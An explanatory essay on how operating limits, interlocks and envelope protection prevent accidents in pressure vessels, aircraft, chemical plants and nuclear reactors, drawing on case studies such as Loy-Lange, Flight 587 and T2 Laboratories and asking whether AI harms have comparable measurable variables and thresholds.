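# Why envelope protection depends on measurable variables with known failure thresholds, and whether AI harms have them

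## How operating limits prevent accidents, and the question they raise for AI

An operating limit is a value of some measured quantity, such as temperature, pressure or speed, that engineers do not let a machine or process pass. Chemical plants, power stations and aircraft depend on such limits. Engineers choose a quantity that changes before something breaks, estimate the value at which it breaks, and install equipment that acts automatically before the quantity reaches that value. Some AI researchers now want the most capable AI systems to meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, so it matters whether the same method could work for AI. A tank of compressed air illustrates most of what the method requires.

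### A tank, a gauge and a valve

If a compressor keeps pumping air into a steel tank, the pressure rises until the tank explodes. *Compressed Gas and Compressed Air Equipment*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the US federal regulations), requires every such tank to have a pressure gauge where people can readily see it and one or more spring-loaded safety valves. Together the valves must release air fast enough to keep the pressure from rising more than 10 percent above the tank's maximum allowable working pressure. Nobody may put another valve between the tank and its safety valves, because closing it would stop them from releasing the tank's air.

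A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as overpressure in the tank. *Safety*, a textbook chapter for people who build software with machine learning, describes a hazard as a condition in which an accident can happen but need not. For example, a tank may stay overpressured for an hour without hurting anyone.

Pressure is a state variable, one of a set of quantities that together determine how a system will behave next. For air in a tank, someone who knows the current pressure and temperature, and how fast air is flowing in and out, can work out the pressure a minute from now without knowing who switched the compressor on or why. The failure threshold is the value at which a physical failure begins, such as the pressure at which the tank's steel starts to give way. Engineers set the operating limit short of that threshold. A tank that would burst at 600 pounds per square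 inch (psi) might have a limit of 150 psi.

An interlock is a device that blocks or forces an action when a measured condition holds, such as a switch that cuts power to the compressor at 150 psi. The safety valve does a similar job using only a spring. Envelope protection goes further by automatically keeping a system inside its operating limits whatever the operator commands. The term comes from aviation, where the envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can safely fly. If the pilot of an Airbus A320 pulls the stick all the way back, the flight computers still keep the wing below the angle at which it stalls and loses lift.

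Such limits differ from sturdier equipment. *Safety* illustrates this with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make a burst less likely, but if the tank does burst, it may do so at a much higher pressure and cause more damage. A relief valve on a tank with thinner walls can prevent more harm because it keeps the gas below the pressure at which a rupture would be violent.

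Larger plants apply the idea to more variables. The federal rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) requires employers to write down safe upper and lower limits for "such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions". Employers must also evaluate what happens if the process goes outside them and give operators the steps for bringing it back.

### Why a count of explosions cannot shut off a compressor

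Pressure rises before a tank bursts, so it is a precursor variable, a quantity that changes before the harm occurs, and it can trigger an interlock. Engineers also need outcome counts, such as the number of tanks that burst last year, but these can't trigger an interlock because they record harm that has already happened.

A count of accidents can't be used to keep a tank within its pressure limit, because the count changes only once it is too late for that tank. For nearly every tank on nearly every day, the count is zero whether the pressure is at half the limit or well past it. The count also doesn't describe any particular tank. *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, defines a standard rate for the most serious events as the number of events divided by total hours worked, times 200,000. A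 company can use that rate to compare itself with its competitors, but no value of the rate could trigger a switch to cut the motor at the right time.

The distinction became contentious in the industry after the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City. Hopkins (2009) quotes the independent panel that reviewed BP's refineries as concluding that the company's reliance on after-the-fact indicators had impaired its ability to detect deterioration. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, also warns that nobody can tell from the rate of lost-time injuries whether a process safety problem is developing.

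CCPS therefore recommends that companies also record near misses. These include any excursion beyond a safe operating limit and any activation of a safety system, such as a high-pressure interlock that shuts off the feed to a polyethylene reactor. Writing about the chemical industry, Forest (2018) argues in *Know Your Limits* that well-chosen limits make good early indicators because responding to an excursion can prevent an incident.

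"Leading indicator" is a looser term than "precursor variable". The share of valve inspections that are overdue may well rise before an accident, and managers should watch it, but it is too slow and too indirect to trigger an automatic response. IChemE cautions that leading metrics do not predict the future. An interlock needs a quantity that bears on what will happen in a particular tank in the next few minutes. Outcome counts are still useful over years, because they help engineers find out whether they set their limits in the right places.

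### Four conditions

A limit on a measured quantity prevents a hazard only if four things are true.

1. Coverage: the watched variables capture every important route to the harm.
2. Measurability: instruments give a true reading of those variables while the system is running.
3. A known threshold: engineers know where failure begins, at least well enough to place a limit short of it.
4. Time to act: once the system crosses the limit, a device or a person can still bring it back before it reaches the threshold.

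Pressure vessels have failed for want of each, and the accidents are instructive because the physics was so ordinary.

Operating limits failed to cover a hazard at the Loy-Lange Box Company, a cardboard maker in St. Louis. *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes the accident. A vessel in the company's steam system had a maximum allowable working pressure of 150 psi and typically ran at about 100 psi. On the morning of April 3, 2017, the bottom of the vessel tore open. The vessel shot out of the building, travelled about 520 feet and fell through the roof of another business. One Loy-Lange employee and three people in the other building died.

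The vessel ruptured because oxygen dissolved in the water had corroded the steel until it could no longer hold the pressure inside, not because the pressure was too high. Investigators did find a relief valve set at 200 psi, where the original had been set at 150. That was a fault, but a valve set at 150 would not have opened at the vessel's usual pressure either. A vessel can rupture because its pressure rises or because its steel thins, and a pressure gauge does not detect thinning.

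The same vessel also no longer had a known failure threshold. In a thin-walled vessel, the stress in the steel is roughly proportional to the pressure times the diameter, divided by the wall thickness, so a wall half as thick fails at about half the pressure. The Loy-Lange vessel needed at least 0.2204 inches of steel to contain its design pressure of 150 psi, and its designers had included no allowance for corrosion. When the bottom leaked in 2012, a repair firm cut out the middle and welded in a patch, leaving a ring of original metal that the CSB concluded was probably already too thin. The firm told investigators that its workers had checked the thickness with a measuring tape. Loy-Lange had no inspection program for the vessel and the city never inspected it, so for more than four years nobody knew what pressure it could bear.

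This gap was fixable. Inspectors can measure wall thickness with ultrasound, so a plant can track thickness as well as pressure and recalculate the threshold as the metal wears. That covers the second route to failure, but only if someone already knows the route exists.

In March 2001, three workers at a plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, began opening a vessel of hot plastic. They did not know that it was under pressure, according to the CSB's *BP Amoco Thermal Decomposition Incident*. Plastic had blocked the gauge, which showed no pressure, according to the safety site H2Tools. After the workers had removed half the bolts, the cover flew off and killed them. Pressure was the right variable to monitor, but the measurement failed dangerously, because the blocked gauge gave the same reading it would have given on a safe vessel.

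Time to act is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let F be the failure threshold, L the operating limit, r the fastest rate at which the pressure can rise and d the delay between crossing the limit and stopping the rise. The limit works only if

(F − L) / r > d.

If the pressure can climb by 5 psi a second and the valve needs 4 seconds to halt it, the limit has to be more than 20 psi below the threshold. This margin is easy to provide when a compressor fills the vessel slowly, but very hard to provide for an explosion inside it. *Explosion relief*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells operators to distinguish between the two cases, because devices that protect against explosions have to work very rapidly and need much larger vents. One option is a bursting disc, a plate that ruptures at a chosen pressure and, according to the HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems*,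 responds within milliseconds.

The other way to satisfy the inequality is to lower L. Duxbury (1987) recommends this for chemical reactors, where a reaction can run away because heat speeds it up and the faster reaction gives off more heat. A relief device set to open well below the design pressure usually opens while the mixture is still fairly cool and the reaction still fairly slow. A lower limit therefore widens the gap and triggers relief while r is small, but it also narrows the range in which the plant can run. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* describes a response zone between the normal range and the safe limit, in which operators or controls correct a deviation, and notes that the time available may be very short. Many processes have no buffer beyond the safe limit, so harm becomes possible as soon as the process crosses it.

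Meeting all four conditions helps only if the protective device is connected and working. At a Goodyear rubber plant in Houston in 2008, operators closed a valve between a heat exchanger and its relief valve to replace a part, and nobody reopened it. The exchanger later ruptured, killing one worker and injuring six, according to the CSB's case study. Better knowledge of the hazard would not have prevented the rupture while the valve stayed closed.

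### From pressure to AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world around it. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check and that shows how far the system keeps to the specification if the world model is right. For the air tank, the world model would describe the behavior of gas and steel, the specification would be "pressure never exceeds 110 percent of the working pressure", and the proof would be a calculation that the valves can vent air faster than the compressor supplies it. The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. A model of the Loy-Lange vessel that left out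 corrosion could have yielded a valid proof, and the vessel would still have burst. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to include every potential future effect that bears on the specification, which is close to what coverage means for a tank.

Writing the specification is the part that changes most between a tank and a general AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues call it "routine in automated controller design", where engineers already specify that a robot must avoid collisions or that a drone must stay within a safe region. They say it becomes harder as AI systems work in more general and open-ended settings, and give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should aim at, so this difficulty is not a reason to prefer another approach. They also expect more capable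 AI to help people write and criticize specifications.

Some AI harms resemble the tank example. *Safety* points out that software causes harm only through its surroundings, either by moving something directly, as when a controller accelerates a vehicle, or by giving people results that they then act on. Engineers can set limits on a vehicle's speed and its distance to the next obstacle. Limits are harder to set for harms that don't involve such physical quantities. Three kinds of these harms come up throughout this subject, and they can overlap.

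Semantic harm depends on what an output or action means in its context, not on its physical form. When medical software suggests a radiation dose to a physician, the same number on the screen may be right for one patient and dangerous for another, so no one can tell from the number alone whether it is safe.

Social harm arises in relations, institutions or populations, and may not be visible in any single interaction. Dalrymple and colleagues mention automated decisions that systematically disadvantage certain groups even when the developers did not intend it. Each loan refusal, for example, might look defensible by itself, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared thousands of them.

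Delayed harm appears long after the actions that caused it. *Safety* counts the contribution of machine-curated social media feeds to mental health problems among the harms of ordinary software. If a feed does contribute to such problems, it probably does so over months of use, and no single evening of scrolling has to look different from the others.

It is not obvious what to measure to prevent harms like these. There may be a measurable quantity that changes before they occur, with a threshold past which things go wrong and enough warning to act. Or there may be no such quantity, but a few conservative limits on what AI systems are allowed to do would still prevent the worst outcomes. The comparison with pressure vessels may also hold for some AI harms and not others, in which case the question is which of the four conditions fails for which harms.

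## Why a few quantities describe the dangerous states of a plant or an aircraft

The Loy-Lange vessel burst in a way that its pressure gauge could not show, so its limits lacked coverage. An airliner has millions of parts and a refinery has thousands of valves, yet pilots and operators avoid most dangerous states by watching a few dozen quantities, and for some hazards a single one is enough. Such coverage is possible partly because physics ties an enormous number of details to a small number of measurable properties, and partly because engineers list the ways a system can hurt people and correct the list after accidents.

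### Two properties of a gas

Two properties are enough to describe the bulk state of the air in a tank, even though a 100-liter tank at 150 psi holds about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules and no computer could store the position and velocity of every one. Under a rule of thermodynamics called the state postulate, two independent properties fix the state of a simple compressible substance, which is one that has a fixed composition and exchanges energy with its surroundings only as heat or by expanding and contracting. Someone who knows the temperature of the air and the volume each kilogram occupies can look up its pressure, its internal energy and every other bulk property. The postulate requires one property for heat and one for each kind of work the substance can do, so a gas that also responded to a magnetic field would need a third.

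A single pressure reading can describe the danger to the tank's wall because it averages the pushes of all the molecules that strike it. Individual strikes are unpredictable, but their total is very steady. If N molecules contribute independently, the random variation in the total, as a share of the total, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. That is 10 percent for a hundred molecules, 1 percent for ten thousand, and about 2 parts in 10 trillion for the tank. The details that the gauge leaves out are therefore too small to affect the steel. This depends on the molecules moving independently. If their motion were coordinated so that they all hit the same wall at the same moment, the average would not indicate the danger.

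The postulate has other conditions, and each sometimes fails in a plant. The two properties must be independent, but temperature and pressure are not independent in boiling water. At sea level the mixture stays at about 100°C whether it is nearly all liquid or nearly all steam, so an operator also needs to know how much of it has boiled. If chemicals are reacting, the composition changes and becomes another variable. The gas must also have had time to settle. During an explosion the pressure varies across the vessel, so no single number describes it. The postulate also applies only to the gas, so two properties of the steam at Loy-Lange could not describe the steel that contained it.

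### One angle in place of several speeds

An aircraft wing benefits from the same kind of averaging. Air molecules strike it in vast numbers, and their combined effect is a lift force that engineers write as

L = ½ ρ V² S C,

where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the area of the wing and C the lift coefficient. For a given wing, C depends mainly on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. As the angle increases, so does C, up to a critical angle that for many wings is around 15 to 18 degrees. Beyond it the airflow separates from the upper surface and the wing stalls.

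Pilots have traditionally guarded against stalls by watching airspeed, and manuals list a stall speed. The trouble is that the stall speed moves. In a level turn the wings tilt, and only the vertical part of the lift holds the aircraft up. If φ is the bank angle and W the weight, then L cos φ must equal W, so the wing has to produce 1/cos φ times the aircraft's weight. Engineers call this ratio of lift to weight the load factor, n, and usually quote it in g. Since the greatest lift the wing can produce grows with the square of the speed, the stall speed grows with the square root of n. For an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots with its wings level, the figures are:

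| Bank angle | Load factor | Stall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 g | 120 knots |
| 30° | 1.15 g | 129 knots |
| 45° | 1.41 g | 143 knots |
| 60° | 2.00 g | 170 knots |

A pilot flying at 150 knots is 30 knots above the stall speed in straight flight and 20 knots below it in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. If the aircraft burned enough fuel to become 20 percent lighter, its wings-level stall speed would drop from 120 knots to about 107. Pulling out of a dive raises the load factor, and therefore the stall speed, even with no bank. Anyone who wanted to prevent stalls with an airspeed limit would have to recalculate it continuously from the weight, the bank and how hard the pilot was pulling.

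The critical angle of attack barely changes in any of these cases. The wing in the 60-degree turn stalls at 170 knots because at that speed it has to reach the critical angle to produce twice the usual lift. A single limit on the angle covers slow flight, steep turns, heavy loads and abrupt pull-ups, because each causes a stall only by pushing the angle too high. A variable gives good coverage when many different causes all have to affect that variable to cause the harm.

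Some conditions do change the critical angle. Flaps on the rear edge of the wing usually lower it, while slats on the front edge raise it. Close to the speed of sound, shock waves make the flow separate earlier, so the angle also depends on the Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound. Designers therefore give the flight computers a different maximum angle for each flap setting and range of Mach numbers, so the computers need three inputs instead of one. Ice is harder to account for because it lowers the critical angle without moving a lever or changing the Mach number, so a computer that relies on those inputs would still use the angle for a clean wing.

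### The flight envelope

Engineers plot the risks of stalling and of breaking the structure on a single diagram, with airspeed along the bottom and load factor up the side. A curve on the left shows the highest load factor the wing can produce at each speed before it stalls. For the 120-knot aircraft, that is 1 g at 120 knots, about 1.6 g at 150 and 2.5 g at 190. Horizontal lines at the top and bottom mark the upward and downward load factors the structure must withstand, and the right-hand edge marks the design dive speed. The area inside is the maneuvering envelope. According to *Flight maneuvering envelope*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, an airliner must meet the strength requirements at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or within the boundary.

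A companion rule, *Limit maneuvering load factors* in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the height of the lines. The upper limit must be at least

2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000),

with W the maximum takeoff weight in pounds, but never less than 2.5, and it need not exceed 3.8. At 50,000 pounds the formula gives exactly 2.5, so every heavier airliner has the same minimum. The lower limit is −1.0 up to cruising speed and then shrinks steadily to zero at the dive speed.

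Once engineers know an aircraft's weight and how it is distributed, airspeed and load factor determine most of the forces on the wing. Engineers can calculate how those forces spread through the structure, so these two numbers can stand in for the stress in thousands of ribs, bolts and panels. For the example aircraft, the upper left corner of the envelope is at 190 knots and 2.5 g. At or below that speed, the aircraft can't exceed 2.5 g however hard the pilot pulls, because the wing stalls first. Designers call a speed chosen on this principle the design maneuvering speed.

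Fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers convert the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, enforce much of this envelope automatically. In normal operation, Airbus computers limit five quantities: angle of attack, load factor, speed, pitch attitude (how far the nose points up or down) and bank angle. They keep the load factor between −1 and 2.5 g when the flaps and slats are in, and between 0 and 2 g when the slats are out. The A320's bank limit is 67 degrees, almost exactly the angle at which a level turn requires 2.5 g. Boeing's 777 protects a similar set but makes the controls heavier instead of blocking the command, so a pilot can exceed the limit by applying more force.

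The load factor rule also lets a designer use lower values than the formula gives if the aircraft has features that make it "impossible to exceed these values in flight". Regulators will therefore accept a reliable limit in place of some of the strength, which they would have no reason to do unless they trusted load factor as a measure of the danger. But the rule assumes symmetrical maneuvers, such as pull-ups and steady turns, which load the two wings equally. It doesn't cover an aircraft swinging sideways.

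### Safety limits in law

Nuclear regulation goes furthest in defining safety by measured quantities. *Technical specifications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes a reactor's safety limits as "limits upon important process variables" needed to protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. Automatic protection must act early enough to correct a problem before the reactor reaches a limit. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005), a template for one manufacturer's reactors, has only two entries in its chapter on safety limits, one for the reactor core and one for the pressure of the coolant system. Operators still have to infer some of the quantities behind these entries from other quantities.

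Chemical plants vary too much for a regulator to list the limits for each one, so the process safety rule in the eCFR names only kinds of quantity, such as temperature, pressure, composition and flow, and leaves the values to employers. The physics of gases and liquids explains this choice fairly well. Temperature and pressure usually fix the state of a known substance, composition identifies the substance, and flows determine how the state will change next. However, Chemical Processing tells auditors not to assume that a company's "safe operating limits" are safe limits in the rule's sense, because the company may have set them for reasons other than safety.

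Both sets of rules cover more than variables. The nuclear rule also covers inspections, materials, administrative procedures and the minimum performance of equipment. Under older NRC guidance, technical specifications should consist of the features "of controlling importance to safety", which include systems and components as well as process variables.

### How engineers find the variables

The nuclear definition describes safety limits as those "found to be necessary", so somebody has to find them. The state postulate guarantees that a few properties describe a gas, but no law of physics gives a list of the ways a plant can kill people.

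Engineers compile the list of quantities to watch through hazard analysis. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), one of the methods the federal process safety rule accepts, a team goes through a plant's diagrams section by section and combines each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a pipe that feeds a reactor, they ask what could cause no flow, more flow or reverse flow, what would happen next, and what would stop it. If reverse flow could carry a reactive chemical back into a storage tank, they add the pressure difference along the pipe to the list. In fault tree analysis, engineers instead start from the harm and work backward to the combinations of events that could cause it.

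The results of the analysis depend on who is on the team and what they know. The eCFR therefore requires the team to include at least one employee with experience of the particular process and someone who knows the analysis method. The team must consider earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, and the employer must have a team update the analysis at least every five years. Before changing the chemicals, equipment or procedures, the employer must also consider how the change affects safety. These requirements imply that a claim of coverage applies to a particular plant run in a particular way, and can go out of date.

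The nuclear rule has a similar provision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a reactor's license must set operating conditions for any item that meets one of four criteria. Three come from the designers' analysis and cover, for example, any variable whose starting value the designers assume in their accident calculations. The fourth covers equipment that "operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment" has shown to be significant to public safety, in case the designers' analysis missed something.

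No procedure can prove that a list of routes to failure is complete. The evidence for completeness is that competent people have looked for other routes and found none, and that none has appeared over a long period of operation. For airliners, this evidence was about as strong as it can be, and the list still had a gap.

### Flight 587

On November 12, 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300-600 took off from New York's Kennedy airport behind a Boeing 747 and flew into its wake. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals right, left, right, left and right again in less than seven seconds. The vertical stabilizer, the upright fin that carries the rudder, broke off. All 260 people aboard died, as did five on the ground.

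Throughout those seconds the aircraft was within its speed limits. *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, puts its speed at 240 to 251 knots. The airline's manual gave the design maneuvering speed as 270 knots, and a company manager told investigators that most of its pilots believed an aircraft below that speed could withstand full rudder one way and then the other. An official pilots' handbook gave this belief some support, stating that below maneuvering speed "any combination of flight control usage" should not create an excessive load.

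The handbook misstated what the maneuvering speed meant. The NTSB explains that engineers calculate this speed by considering each axis of motion separately and assuming one full control input, followed by a return to steady flight. For the fin, the certification rule described a single maneuver. The pilot suddenly applies full rudder, holds it until the aircraft has swung sideways and settled at a steady angle to the airflow, and then returns the rudder to neutral. The rule did not include a rudder input in the opposite direction.

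Rudder reversals are dangerous because they can increase both the aircraft's swing and the load on its fin. When a pilot suddenly applies full rudder, the sideslip angle (the angle between the aircraft's nose and its direction of travel) first overshoots to about 1.5 or 1.6 times its eventual steady value. At that point the forces on the fin from the rudder and the sideslip partly cancel. If the pilot now reverses the rudder, the two forces add together. Another reversal, timed to match the swing, starts from a larger sideslip and produces a larger one still. On Flight 587 the angle reached about 4 degrees, then 7, then between 11 and 12, and the fin broke at about twice the greatest load its designers expected in service.

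The aircraft had a limiter that reduced how far the rudder could move as airspeed rose, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned. But the load on the fin also depended on the sideslip, which nothing limited. The yaw damper, which makes small rudder movements to calm sideways oscillations, would have slowed their build-up, but the first officer's pressure on the pedals overrode it. Some other airliners limit the hydraulic force available to the rudder. This responds more directly to the load on the fin, because the rudder can't push against very high air loads whatever the pilot commands.

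The load depended on the aircraft's history only because that history produced a large sideslip angle, which is an ordinary physical quantity. A limit on the aircraft's present state could have captured the load, but the envelope did not include sideslip angle, a variable engineers already understood. Engineers can close a gap of this kind once someone has identified it, and *Airworthiness Standards*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, now includes a section titled "Rudder control reversal conditions".

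The gap went unnoticed because aircraft very rarely met the conditions that would have exposed it. An engineer from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) testified that no historical evidence since 1953 had suggested that the design loads for the fin were inadequate, and an Airbus specialist pointed to more than 40 million flight hours on the company's composite structures. The NTSB's report does describe other Airbus fins that reached high loads, including in incidents in 1991 and 1997. But pilots seldom use much rudder at high speed. They use it to line up with the runway in a crosswind or to keep straight after an engine fails. The 40 million hours are therefore weak evidence about high fin loads, though good evidence about the conditions in which the aircraft usually flew.

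From the mid-1990s, some airlines, including American, taught pilots that the rudder could help roll an aircraft out of an upset. Manufacturers had not designed or certified it for that purpose. American's course also included a simulator exercise in which a 747's wake appeared to roll an A300 past 90 degrees, while the software secretly disabled the controls for the first part of the roll. The NTSB concluded that this could have taught the first officer to expect violent wakes and respond with large control movements. The new training had made an untested route to a dangerous state more likely, even though the aircraft and its envelope had not changed.

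### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson has long argued, most fully in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), that analysts focus too much on broken parts. She considers reliability and safety different properties, because components that all meet their specifications can still interact in ways that cause an accident.

One of her examples is a chemical reactor in which a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers were told to make the software sound an alarm and leave all its controls unchanged if anything went wrong in the plant. One day the software received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it did as specified. It happened to have just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. Although no component had failed, the reactor overheated, the relief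 valve opened and the contents escaped into the air.

Flight 587 fits her argument closely. The NTSB found no fault in the aircraft's maintenance, the pilots' qualifications or the controllers' work, and concluded that the fin performed consistently with its design and certification (findings republished by the FAA, 2022). The board did criticize the rudder's very light pedals and the airline's training. But the rudder system met every certification standard in force, and the training had the sensible aim of preparing pilots for upsets. An analyst who checked how each part of the aircraft might break would probably not have foreseen this accident.

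This is a serious objection to that style of analysis, but it is weaker against limits on state variables, and in one respect it supports them. The relief valve on Leveson's reactor opened because the pressure was high. It would have opened whether the cause was a stuck valve, a careless operator or a software instruction that made sense to the person who wrote it. A limit on pressure doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause, but it does require someone to have identified the harm correctly. The valve kept the vessel from bursting by releasing the chemicals, so the pressure limit protected against rupture but not against a toxic release.

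Leveson's alternative treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts write down the constraints a system must obey, such as a rule that a train must not move with its doors open, and then ask how software, operators, managers and regulators might each fail to enforce them. This brings in causes that no gauge on the aircraft could have shown, including a misleading simulator exercise and a false belief about maneuvering speed, so it is better for finding out why the first officer pushed the pedals as he did. But nobody needed to know why in order to stop the fin from breaking. The fin could break in that flight only if the load on it grew too large, and the load depended on airspeed, sideslip and rudder angle. A control system that kept those three within bounds would have protected the aircraft against his mistake and against others that nobody had anticipated.

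## How failure thresholds are found, and what happens without one

The fin of Flight 587 broke at about twice the greatest load its designers expected in service. The NTSB could judge that it had performed as designed only because engineers already knew roughly what load would break it. Engineers mostly learn such limits by breaking things on purpose. The results apply to the conditions tested, and several serious accidents and regulatory problems have come from conditions the tests left out.

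### Breaking things on purpose

Airliner designers use a limit load, which is the greatest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service, and an ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the limit load. Under US rules, the structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. For an aircraft designed to a limit load of 2.5 g, the ultimate load corresponds to 3.75 g.

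In January 1995, Boeing pulled the wings of a complete 777 airframe upward until they broke at 154 percent of the limit load, with the tips about 24 feet above their normal position. Airbus did the same to an A380 in 2006, and its wing broke between 145 and 150 percent, slightly short of the target. Airbus then added a small amount of reinforcement. Both results were within a few percent of the designers' target, but each company broke only one airframe.

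Two pieces of the same alloy from different batches break at slightly different loads, so testing one specimen isn't enough. Designers test many small samples and use a strength well below the average. Where the failure of one part could cause the whole structure to fail, US rules require designers to use a strength that 99 percent of the material will exceed, established with 95 percent confidence.

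The same reasoning gives a limit for the air tank. Suppose a manufacturer pumps water into five new tanks until they burst, at 600, 615, 630, 640 and 655 psi. The lowest figure is a poor guide to the weakest tank the company will sell. The chance that five tanks include at least one from the weakest tenth is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). The company would need to burst 29 tanks to be 95 percent sure of including one from the weakest tenth, and 299 to be equally sure of including one from the weakest hundredth.

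Few companies will burst 299 tanks, so engineers usually assume that the strengths follow a bell curve. The five results average 628 psi with a standard deviation of about 21. Standard statistical tables for a sample of five then imply, with 95 percent confidence, that 99 percent of tanks will hold at least 505 psi. That is 95 psi below the lowest burst. The gauge might also read 10 psi too low, and with the slow valve from the earlier example the pressure would overshoot by 20 psi. The highest defensible limit is therefore

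600 − 95 − 10 − 20 = 475 psi.

A real tank of this strength would probably have a limit nearer 150 psi. The rest of the gap is a margin for problems that tests on five new tanks full of cold water could not detect, such as rust, bad welds, dents and the effects of years of filling and emptying. Nobody calculates that part from a list of causes. US regulators adopted the 1.5 factor for aircraft in the 1930s, before engineers could estimate the probability that a wing would fail, and the main reason to trust it now is that wings designed to it very rarely break. Such a margin can absorb moderate errors in the estimated threshold, but it can't help much if the real threshold is in a different variable.

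### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a gasoline additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor. On December 19, 2007, while operators were making the 175th batch, the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people and injured 32, most of them at neighboring businesses.

According to the CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the reactor had a maximum working pressure of 600 psi, and employees said its rupture disk would open at 400. Operators could see both temperature and pressure on a screen. The company knew roughly what pressure the vessel could bear, but it didn't know the temperature at which the chemicals inside would start a different reaction.

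In the first step, molten sodium reacted with a chemical called MCPD and gave off heat and hydrogen. Operators turned off the heating at about 300°F, let the reaction warm itself, and started the cooling water at about 360°F. When the CSB had the recipe tested in sealed cells, a second, far more violent reaction between the sodium and the solvent began above 390°F. The normal procedure therefore brought the batch to within about 30 degrees of a threshold that the owners probably didn't know about.

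The owners had run about 110 test batches in a one-liter glass reactor before building the plant. The owner who ran the tests told investigators that the temperature had never exceeded 380°F and that he had never seen extreme heating. Both statements may well be true, because the reaction that destroyed the plant starts at 390°F, 10 degrees hotter than his tests reached. More batches at the same temperatures would not have revealed it.

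The small reactor was also misleading because it sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling. The production reactor held about 9,300 times as much, and a vessel's volume grows faster than its surface as it gets larger. If the two reactors had the same shape, each liter in the large one had only about a twentieth as much wall through which to lose heat. The first, fifth and tenth production batches heated up unexpectedly. T2 changed the recipe each time instead of isolating the cause, and at batch 42 it made the batches a third larger. One of its consultants had identified the need for a HAZOP, but the CSB found no evidence that T2 carried one out.

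On the day of the explosion the cooling failed, and the batch passed 390°F. In the test cells, the second reaction raised the pressure at about 32,000 psi a minute, or more than 500 psi a second. If the full-size reactor behaved similarly, it went from 400 psi to 600 in less than half a second. The vessel could probably hold more than 600 psi, since its builders had designed it for 1,200, but at that rate the pressure would have reached 1,200 about a second later.

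The CSB concluded that once the second reaction had begun, a relief device of any size set at 400 psi probably could not have saved the reactor. A disk set at 75 psi probably would have saved it, because it would have opened during the first reaction and let the MCPD and solvent boil off, removing both heat and fuel. Duxbury recommended the same remedy for runaway reactions in general. The 75 psi setting is only 25 psi above the pressure at which operators normally ran this step, much lower than anyone would choose from the strength of the 600 psi vessel alone.

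### The 2200°F limit on reactor fuel

T2's owners had no experience with reactive chemistry, and better-informed people would probably have found the second reaction. The temperature limit for nuclear fuel cladding is a harder case, because experts tested the material carefully, argued about it in public and still missed something.

The uranium fuel in most power reactors sits in long zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding, with walls about 0.6 millimeters thick. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the tubes heat up in steam until emergency pumps flood the core again. US rules require reactor owners to show by calculation that in such an accident no tube would exceed 2200°F and no more than 17 percent of its wall would react with the steam. The temperature limit is more than 1,000 degrees below the tubes' melting point because hot zirconium absorbs oxygen from steam and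 becomes brittle. Brittle tubes could shatter when cold water hits them, or afterward, and leave a heap of fragments that water can't cool.

*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces both numbers to a public hearing in 1973 and to experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. (A LOCA is a loss-of-coolant accident.) D. O. Hobson, a researcher at Oak Ridge, heated pieces of tube in steam, dropped them into water, cut them into short rings and crushed the rings. He then fitted the broken pieces back together to see whether the metal had bent at all before it cracked.

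For tubes heated to 2200°F or less, he could predict the result from the thickness of the brittle layers. At about 275°F, roughly the temperature of the core once water has returned, rings lost all their ductility when those layers made up about 44 percent of the original wall. But six samples heated to 2400°F all broke without bending, even though they had been in the furnace for only two minutes and more than 65 percent of the wall was still metal that should have bent. They broke because this metal can dissolve more than about 0.7 percent oxygen by weight at 2400°F, which makes it brittle too, whereas at 2200°F it can't hold that much.

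The highest test temperature at which Hobson's rule worked was 2200°F, and the next tests were 200 degrees hotter. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, decided that the data "would not support a choice of a less conservative limit". It did not think anyone could anticipate every force on the tubes, so instead of relying on calculations of those forces, it required the metal to stay slightly ductile as protection.

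Regulators derived the 17 percent limit indirectly, from the 44 percent figure, using the Baker-Just equation for how fast zirconium reacts with steam. Hache and Chung pointed out that a more accurate formula would have produced a limit below 17 percent. An owner who switches to a more accurate formula but keeps the 17 percent limit may therefore have less protection than the regulators intended.

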